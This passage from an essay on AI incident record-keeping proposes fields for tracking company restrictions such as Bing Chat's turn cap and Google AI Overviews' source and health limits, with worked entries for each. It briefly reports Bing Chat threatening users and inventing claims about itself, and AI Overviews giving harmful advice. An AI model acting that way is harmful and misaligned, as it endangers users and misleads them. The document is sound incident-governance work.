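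It is unclear whether the first two changes worked, because a few successful tricks don't show how many nonsense searches or jokes Google now catches. There is stronger evidence of problems with health searches. By 2026 people could easily get Overviews on serious medical questions, and both The Guardian and the HealthBench study found potentially harmful advice in them. Google did not say which health searches it had limited in 2024, so those particular limits may still work.

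## Writing the record and keeping it open

Several verdicts on Google's changes hold only for June 2024, or only for the exact searches that somebody tried. Copying a verdict into a database without those conditions will mislead later readers, but most reporting forms have no place to record the conditions. The forms collect a lot of detail about the failure and very little about what the company did next.

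### How often companies respond

In December 2022 the AI Incident Database launched a form that lets companies submit their own account of an incident. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, took the idea from computer security, where organisations have established ways of reporting attacks on themselves so that others can learn. To encourage companies to take part, the database planned to praise them on its website.

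According to the AI Incident Database, a response typically explains what happened, why it happened, what the company has done to put things right, and how it will prevent a repeat. The database gives two examples, and neither has much on prevention. After a security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre, its maker described the robots' sensors and the 25,000 miles they had driven. After fake accounts with AI-generated faces spread political messages, Facebook reported exactly how many accounts and pages it had removed.

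In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed the 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Only 48 of them, or 5%, had a report that the editors had tagged as a response. The share rises to 5.8% without the incidents added before the response initiative began, when no one was looking for responses.

Even 5.8% is too high an estimate of how often companies respond. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but many described the reactions of victims, parents or politicians, or quoted a company's answer to a journalist. By the researchers' count, 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. About five did, so at most five of the 962 incidents had one. In those responses, the companies promised to improve but didn't explain how.

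Companies publish more than the entries include, because editors can only tag what somebody submits. For example, entry 693 is missing Google's post of 30 May 2024.

Companies also write little about AI incidents in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where they must warn investors about important risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its risk warnings to refer to what had happened. The study did not count blog posts, so it would have missed the announcements about Bing Chat and AI Overviews.

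By these standards, Microsoft and Google were unusually forthcoming. Google's post covers all four of the database's points. Microsoft's announcement of the turn cap gives a cause and a remedy but doesn't mention the threats. Neither company published failure rates from before and after its change, so even a response that meets the database's definition may not help anyone judge whether a restriction worked.

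### What the reporting forms leave out

The OECD's 2025 framework has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Perset and colleagues give no guidance on corrective action, but criterion 27 in their Annex B records "action(s) taken". The submitter can choose prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation, or specify something else. The criterion is optional and is mainly for people from the organisation that developed or deployed the system to describe what the organisation did.

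A recorder could enter Bing Chat's turn cap there as "mitigation", but the same word would describe a cap of 5 turns and a cap of 30. The framework also has no criterion for later changes or for whether the action worked. One of its four models was an OECD portal for product recalls, where each entry includes the action chosen. A single line may be enough for a recall, but perhaps not for Bing Chat's limits, which Microsoft raised seven times in fifteen weeks.

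Criterion 28, also optional, is for the steps that reproduce the incident. It is worth filling in because it lets someone repeat the test after the company changes the limit.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET proposal for mandatory reporting, lists nine components for incident reports. One is "incident response", such as mitigation or termination. Another is context, which includes existing safeguards. If Bing Chat had threatened someone in March 2023, a report could have mentioned the turn limit in force at the time.

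But Dixon and Frase would make reporting hazards voluntary, so a company would not have to report a danger, or what it had done to limit it, unless someone had been harmed or nearly harmed. They also suggest a shorter form for the public that focuses on the incident, the system and the circumstances. Outsiders often discover that a restriction has failed, but they might have nowhere on this form to record it.

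Dixon and Frase also include a start and an end date, but the end date is hard to fill in when a company restricts a product. It could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same ambiguity in the European Commission's draft template. Nobody outside Microsoft knows either date for Bing Chat. The date of the cap, 17 February 2023, is easy to find but doesn't establish either one.

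In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose 30 fields for incident records. These include the software version and the cause of the incident, which they found in neither of the two main public databases. None of the 30 fields records what the company did afterwards.

The reporting principles from Sidhu and colleagues come closest to what is needed for recording a restriction. Submitters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and link later reports to the first by its ID. They also mark information as known, estimated or unknown. A first report can therefore be short and uncertain, as long as somebody adds to it.

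The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that providers of high-risk systems may send an incomplete first report and a complete one later. They must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's requirement that providers of the most capable general-purpose models report "possible corrective measures" together with serious incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems go to the authorities, and that the Act does not require providers to publish them. Public databases may therefore gain little from these reports.

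### Fields for a restriction

The eight fields below are a proposal and do not come from any existing scheme. The recorder completes a separate set for each restriction and attaches it to the entry for the failure.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Limit | What the company limited and by how much, with the previous value |
| Dates | The start date and every later change, each marked as known, estimated or unknown |
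| Stated cause | The explanation, who gave it and when, including any earlier explanations |
| What the limit acts on | For example session length, choice of sources, or the model itself |
| Failures not covered | Known failures that the limit could not have prevented, and ways round it |
| Evidence of effect | Each result, its date and who produced it |
| Status | Repaired, contained, displaced, hidden or unknown, with the setting and date |
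| Closing and reopening | The evidence that would close the entry, and the events that would reopen it |

Dates need particular care because a wrong start date for a restriction, such as 30 May 2024 for all of Google's changes, makes any before-and-after comparison unreliable. For 865 of their 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date under which a database listed the incident, because the records did not report when the harm began.

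The evidence field should say who measured each result, because the people who measure these products often have something to gain, though their figures may still be right. Microsoft wanted to show that longer chats were safe, and BrightEdge sells tools to companies that worry about their place in Google's results.

"Hidden" requires evidence that people are at least reporting fewer failures. Without that evidence, the recorder should write "unknown". If the failures plainly continue, none of the five labels fits and the recorder should write "not contained".

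### The entry for Bing Chat

| Field | Turn cap |
|---|---|
| Limit | 5 turns per session and 50 per day; previously no cap |
| Dates | Start: 17 February 2023. Microsoft raised the session limit to 6 (21 February), 8 (by 7 March, exact date unknown), 10 (8 March), 15 (14 March), 20 (25 March) and 30 (1 June). Later changes: unknown |
| Stated cause | Microsoft, 15 February: long sessions confuse the model, and it can copy the user's tone. Microsoft, 17 February: confusion only. Parakhin, 18 February: the model makes things up about itself |
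| What the limit acts on | The length of a session |
| Failures not covered | Bad replies in the first five turns; web pages about the chatbot; old conversations pasted into a new session |
| Evidence of effect | Microsoft: no failure rates. Press and users: no new wave of threats as the cap rose, but other changes could explain this |
| Status | Contained for hostility that took more than five turns to develop, 17–21 February 2023; hidden for the hazard as a whole after 25 March 2023 |
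| Closing and reopening | Close if tests with the cap and refusals switched off no longer produce the threats, or if Microsoft replaces the system. Reopen if the same system produces them again |

The daily limit changed on a slightly different schedule, so a full entry would list its dates too. Bing Chat's refusals to discuss itself need their own fields, many of which would read "unknown".

### The entry for AI Overviews

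Google announced several changes at once, and they had different results, so a single status would be wrong for some of them. The table covers two of the changes.

| Field | Less user-generated content | Further limits for health |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Fewer forum posts and similar pages as sources; amount unknown | Fewer Overviews on health searches; which searches and how many, unknown |
| Dates | Google announced the change on 30 May 2024. Start and later changes: unknown | Google announced the change on 30 May 2024. Start and later changes: unknown |
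| Stated cause | Google: such content can give misleading advice | Unknown; Google named no particular error |
| What the limit acts on | Which sources the system may use | Whether an Overview appears |
| Failures not covered | Bad advice that a news site repeats | A question about wild mushrooms on 31 May 2024; most detailed health questions by 2026 |
| Evidence of effect | BrightEdge: Reddit citations fell by 85.71% in June 2024. The Verge: the glue advice returned that month | Trackers in June 2024: Overviews on anything from 0.44% to 63% of health terms. Researchers in September 2026: Overviews on 96.4% of detailed health questions |
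| Status | Contained for Reddit in June 2024; displaced in the glue case; unknown since | Not contained by 2026; unknown for the particular searches that Google limited |
| Closing and reopening | Close if repeated tests show that the system no longer presents jokes as advice, whatever the source. Reopen if it does so again | Close if repeated tests, including reworded searches, find no harmful advice. Reopen if a harmful answer appears |

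The health column has more gaps because Google never named the searches it had limited.

### When to close an entry and when to reopen it

An entry can be closed only when someone has tested a repair by lifting the limit and repeating the inputs that used to cause the failure, or when the company has withdrawn or replaced the system. A status of "contained" doesn't justify closing the entry, because the cause remains and the company can loosen the limit at any time.

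A recorder can close an entry even if nobody has solved the problem. By February 2024 Microsoft had renamed Bing Chat to Copilot and changed its models and instructions. A recorder could then have closed the 2023 entry with the note "system replaced, cause never established" and left the status as "hidden". Copilot's hostile replies that month would have gone into a new entry linked to the old one.

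A recorder should recheck an open entry when the company changes the limit or installs a new model, or when somebody reports the failure again. Since some changes go unannounced, scheduled checks also make sense, perhaps after one month, six months and a year.

The first check would have been the most useful for both products. On 17 March 2023, a month after Microsoft introduced the cap, a recorder would have found a limit of 15 turns instead of 5. A month after Google's post, the glue advice had returned. A check of AI Overviews after a year would have found the explanations of invented sayings. Checks on this schedule would have missed The Guardian's investigation of health answers in January 2026, so the recorder should also check whenever a new failure appears.

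### Four common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to close the entry when the company announces a restriction, because news coverage often stops then. Readers can spot this mistake when the latest date in the entry is the date of the announcement. A Bing Chat entry that ended on 17 February 2023 would have given the wrong limit within four days.

Some recorders treat the company's explanation as the cause. Their entries state the cause without saying who gave it or when, and it often matches the remedy. The title of entry 477 repeats Microsoft's explanation by referring to "Extended Conversations", though several of the published exchanges went wrong within three turns. A safer title would describe only what the chatbot did.

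A quiet loosening is harder to notice. It may surface when users describe something the recorded limit should prevent, such as a seven-turn conversation under a cap of six. Microsoft's increase to eight turns came to light only through a software fault. For AI Overviews, the person keeping the record can watch a tracker that uses the same search terms each month. In Semrush's tracking, the share of searches that triggered an AI Overview nearly quadrupled between January and July 2025. That doesn't show which limits Google had loosened, if any, but it was a good reason to look again.

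The last mistake is to file a recurrence as an unrelated event, which leaves two unlinked entries for the same system with much the same output. The glue advice of June 2024 is easy to misfile this way because it cited a news site instead of Reddit. Without a link to the original entry, readers may take it for one more silly answer and miss the evidence that the limit on forum posts had left a gap.

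An editor can also merge too much, for example by treating Copilot's replies in 2024 as proof that the Bing Chat problem had returned. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. By linking the entries, an editor can record the connection without settling that question.

### The cost of follow-up, and three fields to keep

All this takes time that many editors don't have. According to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, incident databases rely on volunteers to enter data and on irregular donations. One prolific contributor told Richards, Benn and Zilka that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when the articles offered nothing new or time ran out.

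Editors also have to divide their time between new incidents and old ones. The AI Incident Database held 759 incidents in September 2024, by Agarwal and Nene's count, and 962 the following March, an increase of more than one a day. An hour spent checking whether Google still limits forum posts leaves less time to record new injuries, and many editors would reasonably put the injuries first.

If each entry needs three 20-minute checks, checking all 962 incidents would take 962 hours, or about 24 working weeks of 40 hours. Checking only the 48 with a tagged response would take just over one week. The tags are a poor guide to which incidents led to a restriction, but the difference in time is why editors should follow up restrictions and leave most other entries alone.

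Editors could also share the work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes how American aviation collects reports from many groups about collisions with wildlife. Air traffic staff submit 7% of the reports and add information to another 7% that others submitted. An AI database could likewise invite users to report a changed limit without writing a new entry. CSET goes further and recommends an independent agency to investigate facts that are not apparent in the first report of an incident.

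Software can help sort incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to label 9,001 of them. On a sample of 100, agreement between its labels and a human's was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A similar program could search the news for changes to a turn cap, but it would miss any change that nobody had written about.

If editors can keep only three fields, they should keep the limit, the dates and the evidence of effect, because these are the hardest to recover later. Several of Bing Chat's limits are known only from executives' tweets and the technology press, and the original thread with Deepa Gupta's complaint is already offline. Readers can usually find the stated cause in the company's announcement, and they can work out from the limit what it acts on and which failures it misses.

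Evidence of whether the restriction worked is more useful in the record than a status such as "contained", though most readers will look for the status first. Readers can work out the status from the evidence, but without it they must trust whoever wrote the status. If there is no evidence, the editor should enter "none published", because readers may take a blank field to mean that the restriction worked.
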